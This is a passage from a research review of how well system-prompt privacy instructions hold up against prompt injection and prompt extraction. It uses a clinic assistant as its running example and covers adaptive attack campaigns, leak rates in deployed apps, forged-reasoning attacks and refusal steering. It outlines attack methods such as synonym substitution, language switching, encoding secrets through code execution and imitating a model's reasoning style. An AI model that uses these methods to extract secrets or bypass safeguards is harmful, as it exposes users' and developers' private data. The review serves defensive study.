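The instruction in that test was vague. It asked for helpful service with the highest level of discretion and security, without saying which items were private or who could have them. *TRAP* included a similar general instruction among the weaker instructions it tested. A plateau found with this wording might therefore disappear with a better instruction.

Wen and colleagues ran another search for better wording. GPT-5 read the conversations with the worst balance of privacy and helpfulness, then rewrote the prompt to prevent similar failures. It did this for ten rounds, each with ten runs of all 15 situations. The final prompt told the assistant to work out what the other person needed for the stated purpose, share only that, and decline the rest. It also banned indirect disclosures, such as confirming a private value with a yes or quoting it from an email.

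The new prompt protected 89.0% of private items against the strategic attackers from the first test. Wen and colleagues then ran a new attack search against it, and protection fell to 55.1%. They attribute the fall to the prompt's long list of prohibitions, which covered the tactics seen in earlier failures but not new ones.

A fixed attack set can greatly overstate a prompt's protection, in this case by almost 34 points. But 55.1% is still more than four times the vague instruction's 11.8%, and helpfulness was 87.0%. A prompt that differed in substance roughly halved the high leak rate in the first comparison, even though the attacker could adapt, so that rate was not a limit on prompting in general.

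*TRAP*'s automatic rewriting found almost no improvement, possibly because its search differed from Wen and colleagues' in two ways. *TRAP*'s rewriter was instructed to avoid conditional wording, while their successful prompt makes disclosure conditional on what the other person needs. *TRAP* also requires the model to use the private item in a tool call, whereas the assistant in their situations can coordinate a meeting without writing the ID number.

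The best prompt tested under renewed attack kept 55.1% of private items safe in an average conversation, which is a rough estimate of the safety ceiling for gpt-4.1-mini in these 15 situations. The ceiling could be higher, because GPT-5 developed only one prompt of this kind. It could also be lower, because the attack search lasted only ten rounds and an attacker who repeated the conversation would probably obtain more.

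A developer could also raise privacy by giving up helpfulness. When Wen and colleagues optimised the prompt for privacy alone, the assistant protected 98.6% of private items in 100 new situations with ordinary attackers, but shared only 45.7% of what it was allowed to share. At the clinic, such an assistant would keep Keller's diagnosis private but fail to confirm many appointments.

The balanced prompt also protected very different shares of private items depending on the model that read it. These results are for the same 100 new situations, again with ordinary attackers:

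| Model | Privacy without an instruction | Privacy with the optimised prompt | Helpfulness with the optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 53.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8% | 75.0% | 84.2% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 36.8% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| gpt-4.1 | 51.4% | 96.2% | 91.2% |

The full gpt-4.1 model was both the most private and the most helpful with this prompt, probably because it could better work out what each person needed. So a detailed privacy instruction may work better with a stronger model. But Wen and colleagues ran their renewed attacks only on gpt-4.1-mini, and only in the 15 situations that GPT-5 had used to write the prompt. Their results therefore don't show whether gpt-4.1 would keep its lead against an attacker that adapted to it.

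### Long campaigns against secrets in a system prompt

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) attacked several defences, each for up to 500 rounds of ten attacks. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing and so has a commercial interest in finding that defences fail without it. The paper recommends the company's product.

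The system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the attacks and ran the assistant, with its safety filters switched off for both. In each round after the first, the attacking program reworked its five best attacks and tried approaches it had rarely or never used. A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained word for word, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. A score of 0.90, equivalent to all three secrets, counted as a critical leak.

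| Defence in the prompt | Round of the critical leak | Attacks by the end of that round |
|---|---|---|
| Security directives, such as a rule never to reveal credentials | 49 | 490 |
| Delimiters that mark the user's message as data | 84 | 840 |
| A stated hierarchy that ranks the system prompt above the user | 247 | 2,470 |
| A sandwich, with security rules at the start and end | 277 | 2,770 |

The security directives are the closest of these to a plain privacy instruction. Attackers got past them partly by asking the assistant to use a secret in a task, such as programming, without asking it to reveal anything. The attacking program also detected when a term led to refusals and replaced it with an innocent synonym, whereas a fixed list of attacks would have kept using the blocked term.

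The campaigns usually produced almost nothing for a long time, then suddenly produced a critical leak. After 25 rounds and 250 attacks, the sandwich prompt's worst score was 0.05, so a developer who stopped testing then would have had little reason to doubt it.

Switching off the safety filters makes the setting less realistic, although it may have made little difference. Without a defensive prompt, Gemini disclosed everything by round 9 with the filters off and by round 10 with them on. Deep and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with the defensive prompts. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a defensive prompt. GPT-5.4 disclosed everything by round 10, while Claude took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one reply. Each model was both attacker and defender, so Claude may have defended more carefully, attacked less effectively, or both.

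The order of the four defences is much less certain than the fact that all of them failed. Deep and colleagues appear to have run only one extended campaign for each, and luck has a large effect on when a breakthrough comes. Suppose two defences are equally strong and every round has the same small chance of a critical leak. The probability that one lasts at least $r$ times as long as the other is then about

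$$\frac{2}{1 + r}$$

The sandwich defence lasted 5.7 times as long as the security directives, but two equally strong defences would differ by at least that much by chance about 30% of the time. This figure is approximate because the attacker's chance of success probably rises as it learns. Still, one campaign against each defence is too little evidence for choosing a sandwich over plain directives.

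Deep and colleagues also combined all their defences except output filtering, which blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Over 500 rounds and 5,000 attacks, 23 replies leaked something, and the worst leak scored 0.10. Revealing one secret word for word would have scored 0.30, so no reply did so. This result conflicts with the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, and with its later claim that the attacker achieved complete disclosure against all nine configurations.

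The combination tested more than prompting, because it also screened incoming messages with a list of suspicious patterns and a separate model. The scoring would have missed a secret that the assistant encoded or spelled out with spaces. The result also comes from only one campaign. A defence that lasts 277 rounds on average, with the same chance of failure in each, has about a 16% chance of surviving 500 rounds. The combination could therefore be much stronger than the sandwich, or only somewhat stronger and lucky.

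*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, November 2026) is a much wider test of a single instruction. The researchers gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it, including through poetry, translation, riddles or games. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, guided by a human researcher, then tried to get the code. It succeeded against 296 models (81.5%). The other 67 were not shown to be safe, because 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17.

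When four models released later are included, the agent obtained the code in 300 cases. In 170 of them it switched to a language other than English, most often French. The instruction mentioned translation, so naming a method of attack in the prompt evidently doesn't always prevent it.

This is strong evidence that a detailed ban can fail at least once on a wide range of models, but weaker evidence about how much the ban helps, because Serpa and colleagues did not compare it with another wording or with no instruction. A single disclosure counted as a failure, however many refusals came before it. The 363 models also include small models and specialised ones, such as those for role-play, so the 81.5% figure shouldn't be applied to the leading models.

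### Newer models and stronger automated attackers

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks from the standard benchmarks had largely stopped working on new leading models by mid-2025. Citing Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, they add that attacks from the human contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, these are transferred attacks, which people wrote earlier against other models, so for a new model they are another fixed attack set.

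Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a stronger automated attacker in November 2026. It has 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent can test 20 attacks per case, for a total of 320. The agents share notes and can see one another's best results, so promising ideas spread quickly. Each team starts with a suggested strategy drawn from attacks that succeeded against an older Gemini model.

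The test has 100 cases. In each, the attacker controls part of a tool result and tries to make the model call an unrelated tool with exactly the right inputs. For example, a model that is booking a tutoring session might have to record someone's blood pressure. The table gives the share of cases in which the model resisted every attack:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, full budget |
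|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Against the weaker attacker, Gemini 4 Argon looked completely secure. When the attacker also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded in 13 cases within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget. The target model was the same in both tests, so a resistance figure means little without the attacker's strength and budget. Gemini 4 Argon's 66% resistance is still a large improvement on the 10% that Gemini 3.8 Flash managed under the same conditions, but it does not show that prompt injection is solved.

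Attackers improved further when they could reuse methods that had worked in earlier cases. In one version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with no stored strategies. The target withstood 150 queries in 35% of cases when the attacker had to start afresh each time, but in only 5% when the attacker could save each successful method. Someone attacking the clinic could likewise begin on each patient's record with whatever had worked on earlier ones. Tests that treat each record separately would not measure this advantage.

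The results could overstate or understate the risk to private data. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless actions to measure whether models follow instructions from the wrong source, and not whether they recognise harm. A model that records an unwanted blood pressure reading might still refuse to disclose a diagnosis. They also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models.

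A smaller comparison used 80 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker's goals were openly harmful, with those outside defences turned on. GLM-5.3 controlled the attack, with 25 queries per case, and succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six cases. The weaker attacker and smaller query budget could account for much of the difference from the main test, but the harmful goals and extra defences may also have lowered the success rate.

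A visitor to the clinic might also have an advantage over these attackers, because developers train models to distrust instructions in tool results, but the assistant is supposed to answer a visitor's message. The tests measured tool calls and included no privacy instruction, so Gemini 4 Argon's 66% can't be used to estimate how well it would keep Keller's diagnosis private. Measuring that would require a detailed privacy prompt like the one GPT-5 wrote for gpt-4.1-mini, a current model to follow it, and an attacker as strong as the one in these tests.

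## Measurements of deployed applications

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in the tests described so far. Developers of real products write their own prompts and run them on models that a platform operator supplies. In June 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* reported that 1,064 of the 1,200 public applications it tested on six commercial platforms (88.7%) leaked their system prompts.

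### The test of 1,200 applications

The platforms were OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and similar services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers chose 200 applications from each, varying in popularity, function and category. They collected extraction requests that open-source security communities had already published, and sent each one ten times because an application may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The set of requests was fixed, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

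The researchers could not check suspected leaks against the real prompts, so they asked developers for confirmation where contact details were available. For the other applications, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies to the same request had consistent content and two researchers independently agreed that it was a leak. They required consistency because a made-up prompt would usually differ from one reply to the next.

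This rule can miss leaks, because an application that disclosed its prompt in three replies out of ten would count as safe, although an attacker needs only one disclosure. It can also count false leaks, because a developer may plant a fake prompt, a known defence, and the model could repeat it consistently. The researchers contacted 368 developers directly, so most of the 1,064 leaks probably rest on the consistency check alone.

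Leak rates ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms. The researchers replaced the platforms' names with letters and did not report which models the applications used or when the tests took place, so the differences can't be traced to a particular model.

### Applications with a privacy instruction

About 52% of the applications that leaked had a privacy instruction, such as a ban on ever giving anyone the prompt. Some also described the prompt as confidential. The 52% figure is not the leak rate of protected applications. That rate can't be calculated because the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak are still hidden, so it is unknown how many of them had such an instruction.

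The possible leak rates nevertheless fall within a fairly narrow range:

| Assumption about the 136 applications that did not leak | Leak rate with a privacy instruction | Leak rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| All had a privacy instruction | 80% | 100% |
| 52% had one, as among those that leaked | 89% | 89% |
| None had one | 100% | 79% |

So at least about four in five protected applications leaked to requests that were already public. If some leaks were partial and left out the privacy instruction, the 52% is too low and the lower limit should be slightly higher.

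It is much less clear how much the instructions helped. They could have lowered the leak rate by as much as 20 percentage points, or not at all. Even obtaining the missing prompts would not fully settle the question, because developers who write a privacy instruction may also build different kinds of applications. A better test would be to rebuild a sample of the applications from their leaked prompts, with and without the instruction, and attack both versions on the same platform.

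### What the leaked prompts contained

Every leaked prompt revealed the application's task and operating rules, which is enough for a competitor to copy much of it. More sensitive material was less common. The numbers of applications below are estimates from the reported percentages:

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
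| Content from a knowledge base, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details, such as a name or home address | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys for other services | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection | 0.8% | 9 |

One popular travel planner had a key for Amap, a mapping service, in its prompt so that it could request routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could also use the key. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers. If a prompt's rules for resisting attacks leak, an attacker can see which requests the model is supposed to refuse and design the next attack more easily.

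Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could extract their prompts. The platforms all acknowledged the reports but disagreed about what kind of problem it was. Alibaba and Baidu rated it a medium-severity vulnerability. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues do not suit a bug bounty programme, because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly.

### Earlier tests of custom GPTs

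Leak rates were already high in 2023. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 216 assistants, 16 from OpenAI and 200 from other developers, soon after OpenAI began letting people build their own. With up to three attempts per attack, they extracted 210 of the 216 system prompts (97.2%) and obtained uploaded files in all 24 cases they tried. Some of the prompts and files explicitly said not to share them.

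The file result depended partly on a flaw in OpenAI's platform. The API returned the names of uploaded files, which the website did not show, and the researchers could include those names in their requests. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time they wrote the paper.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small test of a popular defensive prompt. It banned the assistant from giving out its exact instructions under any circumstances and supplied a fixed refusal. They used it to protect the system prompt of OpenAI's image-generation GPT, and adapted it to protect an uploaded file. For each secret, they built one GPT that could run code and one that could not. Four of the researchers, all experienced in attacking language models, then had ten attempts each at every GPT. The table shows the attempt on which each succeeded:

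| Expert | System prompt, no code | System prompt, with code | File, no code | File, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Failed | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | Failed | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The paper states that the experts bypassed the defence in all cases. Each GPT's defence failed against at least one expert, but three experts failed to get the system prompt from the GPT that could not run code.

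The defensive prompt may have slowed the experts down. If they had been limited to three attempts, as in the main test, they would have succeeded in only 4 of the 16 cases. The comparison with the main test is loose because the experts wrote their own requests and attacked different GPTs. A real attacker could also send far more than ten messages.

The experts could use code execution to get the protected text without asking for it outright, for example by requesting a calculation on the text or an encoded copy of it. The instruction protecting the file banned handing it over but did not mention the system prompt, so an expert could ask for the assistant's instructions and sometimes receive the file as part of them. This looks like a recognition failure caused by a narrow rule.

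A year later, Nie, Wang and colleagues (*PrivAgent*, 2024) automated the attack. They trained a small open model to write extraction requests, rewarding it more when the target's reply was closer to a system prompt they already knew. They then tested 12 popular GPT Store applications with the requests this model had developed against GPT-4o. These requests succeeded on all 12 applications, while a set of handwritten ones succeeded on 9. With so few applications, the difference could easily be due to chance.

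People judged success here because the true prompts were unknown, so the successes may include incomplete or slightly inaccurate copies. When Nie and colleagues tested GPT-4o with known system prompts, the best replies to their requests averaged 0.77 on a measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match.

When the researchers screened the requests with PromptGuard, a filter meant to detect attacks, the number of applications on which the handwritten requests worked fell from 9 to none, but the trained model's requests still worked on all 12. Nie and colleagues suspect that PromptGuard had already been exposed to wording like that of the handwritten requests, but not to attacks like the trained model's.

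### What a leaked prompt implies for patient records

Tests of deployed applications include things that laboratory tests usually leave out, such as the wording developers choose, the secrets they store, and any protections the platform adds. These tests are good evidence that prompt extraction is common, but weaker evidence about whether a privacy instruction would protect Keller's diagnosis.

The researchers found no privacy instruction in nearly half of the applications that leaked in the 2026 test, so those leaks did not violate any rule the developers wrote. The same is true of an unknown number of the custom GPTs from 2023.

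An application usually gives every visitor the same system prompt, so one successful extraction exposes all of it. Keller's record, by contrast, enters the clinic's prompt only after someone gives her name, so an attacker would have to repeat the attack for each patient. These studies did not test whether models are less likely to reveal a diagnosis than general instructions.

The uploaded files from 2023 and the private documents in the 2026 leaks come closest to the clinic's case, because developers gave both to their assistants to work with. These cases show that such material can leak along with the instructions. But neither study measured how often an assistant discloses one person's details when its prompt clearly forbids it.

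A leaked prompt can still help an attacker reach other data. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* describes a reported vulnerability in the coding assistant Windsurf that let attackers use details from its prompt to misuse a tool for reading web pages and send out configuration files. The clinic's prompt might similarly reveal which tool looks up patients and what information it requires.

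The extraction rates from 2023, 2025 and 2026 do not form a trend, because the studies used different applications, requests, numbers of attempts and definitions of success. The models also changed. According to replies from 2023, the custom GPTs ran on GPT-4, but by the 2025 test they ran on newer models. A platform can replace the model behind an application while the prompt stays the same, so a developer's test results can go out of date without warning.

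### OWASP's guidance on system prompts

OWASP, a security community that publishes ranked lists of software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It argues that the real danger comes from storing passwords in the prompt, or relying on the model to decide who may see what, rather than from disclosure of the wording. Attackers can work out many of the rules from the application's behaviour without seeing the exact text.

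OWASP therefore recommends keeping sensitive data in systems that the model does not access directly, and controlling access with ordinary software, whose decisions are predictable and can be inspected. It also recommends that a separate system check the model's output. If an application's tasks need different levels of access, each task should have its own agent with only the permissions it requires.

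OWASP (2026) published a newer edition of the list on 3 August 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the new edition renames the category "hidden context exposure" and extends it to any text that users are not meant to see but an attacker can read back. Keller's record would now belong in the same category as the system prompt. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in the announcement that security must be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, with enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

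This advice works well for the access keys in the 2026 leaks. The travel planner's model had to choose a route request, but the surrounding software could have added the Amap key afterwards. The advice helps less when a developer wants to keep the instructions themselves private, because the model has to read them to follow them. The clinic's problem is closer to the travel planner's. Its assistant needs Keller's appointment time, which the software can supply without putting her diagnosis or telephone number in the prompt.

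## Measurements inside the model: how later text overrides the privacy instruction

A reply that reveals Keller's diagnosis doesn't show whether a recognition failure or a priority failure caused the leak. With open models, researchers can look for the cause in what the model computes before it writes anything. Most of this work concerns harmful content rather than private data.

### How researchers read a property and change it

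As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, about 4,000 of them in a typical 7-billion-parameter model. The model adds each layer's output to a running total, which the next layer takes as input.

Researchers read a property from these numbers with a probe, a simple classifier that they build in four steps:

1. They collect texts that differ in the property and in as little else as possible.
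2. They run the model on the texts and record the activations.
3. They train the classifier to predict the property from the activations.
4. They test it on texts of a different kind, to check that it has not learned an accident of the first set.

For a yes-or-no property, the probe is usually

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ come from the training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

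A probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether it affects the reply, researchers have to change it. They often start by averaging the activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\hat{u}$. They can strengthen or remove it while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \hat{u} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

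Suppose a model had only two activations, $h = (5, 2)$, and the direction were $(0.6, 0.8)$. The amount of the property in $h$ is $5 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4.6$. Adding the direction with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(6.2, 3.6)$ and raises the amount to 6.6. Removing it from $h$ gives $(2.24, -1.68)$ and lowers the amount to 0. If adding or removing the direction changes the model's replies, and a random direction of the same size has much less effect, the direction probably helps cause the behaviour.

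Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this with Falcon-Mamba-7B, an open model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The unmodified model gave unsafe replies to 10.5% of plain harmful requests. Removing its refusal direction raised the rate to 41.5%, while removing a random direction resulted in a rate of about 9%.

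They also found that a probe could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones very well by reading one internal setting in each layer, but that this setting did not control refusals. When they held it constant, the model still refused about as often as before. If a probe could read "private" from a model's activations, that would therefore be weak evidence that this information affects what the model discloses.

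### How models infer who is speaking

In March 2026, Ye and colleagues built probes for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. They put each of 250 passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for every role. The words were the same in all five versions, so a probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations.

The probes also worked on real conversations, which they had not been trained on. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the probe for gpt-oss-20b gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when every role marker was removed and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user text. In the latter case, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. The style of the text affected the activations almost as much as the correct marker did, and it outweighed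 a false marker.

Ye and colleagues found the same thing in four open models when they marked messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. The average probability that the text was user text fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points and stayed between 76% and 88%. The referral letter with a hidden instruction is a similar case. The software marks the letter as a document, but a sentence in it that reads like a request from the receptionist may still register as one.

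To test whether this matters for attacks, the researchers added a forged passage to each of 313 harmful requests. The passage imitated the target model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the forgery. With it, both gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%.

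The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries that gave an absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. The style mattered a great deal. Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the forgeries with the same argument but fewer features of the target's style:

| Change to the forged passage, gpt-oss-20b | Average probability of being reasoning | Attack success rate, share of requests |
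|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns replaced | 75% | 58% |
| Most typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into normal prose | 42% | 26% |
| All of these features removed | 20% | 10% |

The researchers then grouped all 626 attempts on the model, both original and fully rewritten forgeries, by the probability that the forged passage was reasoning. The attack success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-probability group to 90% in the highest.

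The paper reports the original forgeries' success rate on gpt-oss-20b inconsistently, so it is unclear how much this result adds to the table. If the rate was 61%, the 90% rate in the top group means that the probe also predicted which of the original forgeries would succeed. But the paper elsewhere gives a rate above 80% for gpt-oss-20b, and the 61% and 10% figures match its averages over all six models. If the rate was above 80%, the rise from 9% to 90% could mostly reflect the difference between the two versions.

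The test on hidden instructions in web pages has better controls. Ye and colleagues placed the same command, to upload a file of secrets, in 212 different frames. Some frames stated in plain words that the command came from the user, and others imitated the message formats of other models. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the command looked least like user text to 70% in the group where it looked most like it. In a regression that held the frame's declared role constant, each 10-point increase in the probe's user probability multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

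In both experiments, the researchers changed the text rather than the activations, so a rewritten forgery may also be less effective for some reason that the role probe doesn't measure. The evidence of cause would be stronger if the attack failed when they removed the "user" or "reasoning" direction from the activations and left the text unchanged.

### What this implies for an override prefix

A clinic visitor is already a user, so sounding like one adds no authority. The visitor's message gains authority only if the model processes it as the developer's text or as the assistant's own reasoning. Forged reasoning can pass as the assistant's own. An instruction-override prefix presumably passes as the developer's text, since many of these prefixes read like a notice from whoever runs the system.

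Ye and colleagues did not test text that sounds like a developer's, and one of their results counts against the idea. In gpt-oss-20b, position mattered far more than style or markers for the system role. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly marked, after the first 100 tokens. The average probability that the inserted prompt was system text was only 5%, while unmarked ordinary text at the very beginning came close to 100%.

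An official-sounding override near the end of a conversation would therefore probably not register as system text in this model, but it may still work. If the clinic's privacy instruction follows a few hundred words about appointments, it may not register strongly as system text either, and then neither instruction would rank much above the other. This is a guess for gpt-oss-20b, because the model's format puts a developer's instructions in a separate developer message, and the probes did not cover that role.

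Familiar override prefixes also do badly in recent tests, including *TRAP* and the attacks on custom GPTs. According to Ye and colleagues, a model can resist an attack by identifying where the text came from or by recognising wording it saw in training. They argue that current models mostly do the second. This would explain why a well-known override fails while forged reasoning, which was new when they tested it, succeeded against the same generation of models. It also suggests that the failures of old overrides are weak evidence that a new one will fail.

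### The position of the privacy instruction

Nobody in this literature has moved a privacy instruction around a prompt, kept everything else fixed and measured the leaks. The closest test comes from Das and colleagues, who in 2025 compared one added safety instruction with a "sandwich" of instructions before and after the system prompt. Their attacks tried to extract the system prompt itself. These are the attack success rates per target, averaged over three fixed attacks:

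| Model | System prompts | One instruction | Instructions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | Short, multilingual | 68.0% | 27.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Short, ChatGPT roles | 64.6% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Long | 74.5% | 58.2% |
| Falcon-3 7B | Short, multilingual | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Falcon-3 7B | Short, ChatGPT roles | 78.7% | 0.4% |
| Falcon-3 7B | Long | 10.0% | 4.0% |

The sandwich did better in every row, but it adds text as well as changing where the instruction appears. If the benefit came from having an instruction at the beginning, it should be largest for long prompts, where a single instruction at the end is furthest from the start. Instead, the gain on both models was largest for short prompts. Repetition or different wording could explain the results just as well. The single-instruction figures were also suspiciously identical for all three attacks, so those measurements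 need repeating, especially the one that gave 78.7%.

Putting the privacy instruction first takes a developer no extra work, and the probe results give some support for doing it. No good estimate exists of how many leaks it would prevent.

### How reliably models rank system text over user text

The instruction hierarchy is the intended order of priority among roles. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for it, classifies prompt injection and system-prompt extraction as failures of the hierarchy when they make a model act against a higher-ranking instruction.

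Models differ in whether they follow the hierarchy at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models with a rule in the system prompt and a conflicting rule in the user's message, on matters such as format or word choice. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user's message, and some were unaffected by which rule was in which place. In the Gemma-4 family, the larger models gave more weight to the system prompt.

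When the system prompt and the user conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. A probe could predict from the model's activations, before it answered, which one it would follow. When the researchers shifted the activations in the direction associated with the system prompt, the model obeyed the system prompt in 53.0% of conflicts, up from 13.2%. Directions that only separated the two outcomes well gave much less control, as with the signal in Falcon-Mamba that could be read but did not affect the output.

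This is better causal evidence than a probe alone, and it suggests that the model weighs the two instructions before it writes. However, a signal that predicts which instruction will win may only reflect a decision the model has already made, rather than which instruction should win. The causal test also covered only one model and four of the benchmark's 41 conflicts, none of them about privacy.

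In gpt-oss-20b, confusion about roles explains part of such failures, but other factors decide much of the outcome. Ye and colleagues took 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted, and used the balance of system and user probability in the activations to predict when the model would follow the user. Given one case in which the model followed the user and one in which it followed the system prompt, this score ranked them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for prompt length and 50% for guessing.

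A developer might try to fix the ranking by stating it in the prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes system prompts that do this, in vague and explicit versions. Its title gives the main finding in the language of signal detection. Response bias is the overall tendency to refuse. Discriminability is how well the model separates requests it should refuse from requests it should answer, often measured as

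$$d' = z(\text{share of forbidden requests refused}) - z(\text{share of allowed requests refused})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose the clinic's assistant refuses 70% of forbidden requests and 20% of allowed ones, so $d'$ is about 1.37. If a stricter prompt changes only the bias and raises the first figure to 90%, the second rises to 47%. Nearly half of the visitors with a proper request would get a refusal.

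Better wording can do more than that, at least for privacy. Wen and colleagues' figures for gpt-4.1-mini against strategic attackers give a $d'$ of about 0.4 with a vague privacy instruction and about 1.25 with a detailed one, even though the attackers had adapted to the detailed one. A statement of rank specifies whose rule takes priority. The detailed instruction also specified what the rule covered, which may be why it improved the separation.

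Another remedy is to train models on conflicting instructions, as *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) does, but that changes the weights, so it isn't in-context privacy alignment.

### Personas and the refusal direction

Role-play does not depend on the model mistaking the speaker, since a visitor who asks for a hospital scene is openly a user making a request. In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan ran tests on harmful requests to look for what role-play changes instead.

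Their defence uses a probe to decide whether a request is harmful and, if it is, strengthens the refusal direction for the whole reply. On Falcon-Mamba, this lowered the success rate of attacks that forced an agreeable opening from 98.0% to 5.0% of requests, and of attacks that used a fictional frame from 87.0% to 16.5%. It was least effective against attacks that used a persona, which still succeeded on 30.0% of requests, down from 81.5%.

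With the defence on, 169 of 200 replies to the persona attack opened with some kind of refusal, up from 13 without it. But 28 of these went on to give the harmful content. Bosco and Srinivasan think the model rebuilds the persona from the prompt as it writes each new token, and that this gradually pulls the reply away from the refusal. In the clinic, the assistant might say it cannot share medical details and then continue the scene until the doctor reads out Keller's diagnosis.

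They inferred this from the finished replies and did not track the persona token by token. The 28 cases of open drift are also fewer than half of the roughly 60 attacks that still succeeded. The better evidence comes from changing the persona directly. They measured what the role-play wording adds to the activations, treated that as a persona direction, and removed it:

| Model and attack | No change | Refusal strengthened | Persona suppressed | Both |
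|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B, role-play | 81.5% | 38.0% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B, role-play, one run | 63.5% | 78.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Mistral-7B, role-play, another run | 86.0% | not reported | not reported | 51.0% |
| Mistral-7B, stronger persona attack | 97.0% | 77.0% | 96.0% | 5.0% |

The figures are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply. The 38.0% for Falcon-Mamba is higher than the main defence's 30.0% because this test changed only one layer.

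Suppressing the persona alone did almost nothing in either model. Combined with strengthening refusal, it lowered attack success by much more than the sum of the two separate effects. On the stronger attack against Mistral, strengthening refusal alone lowered success by 20 points, suppressing the persona alone lowered it by 1 point, and doing both lowered it by 92 points. This would be expected if the persona counteracts refusal but does not itself cause the model to comply, because suppressing it would then help little unless refusal were also strengthened.

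The two role-play runs on Mistral start from rates 22.5 points apart, and the discussion that reports both doesn't explain the gap. It is probably too large to be chance, so the runs likely differed in something, such as the prompts, the length of the replies or the settings. The 78.0% and the 51.0% should therefore be compared only with the starting rates of their own runs.

The rise from 63.5% to 78.0% is odd, since strengthening refusal should not make an attack more successful. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute it to more replies that begin with a refusal and then comply. The push may also have damaged the text, and the judge may have counted the damaged replies as compliance, as it did with broken, repetitive output in a different test of theirs.

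The two-part fix also failed on two other models with different designs, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. The researchers say the fix must be tuned for each model. Persona and refusal are separate influences in Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, but this does not yet explain role-play in general.

### Competing objectives

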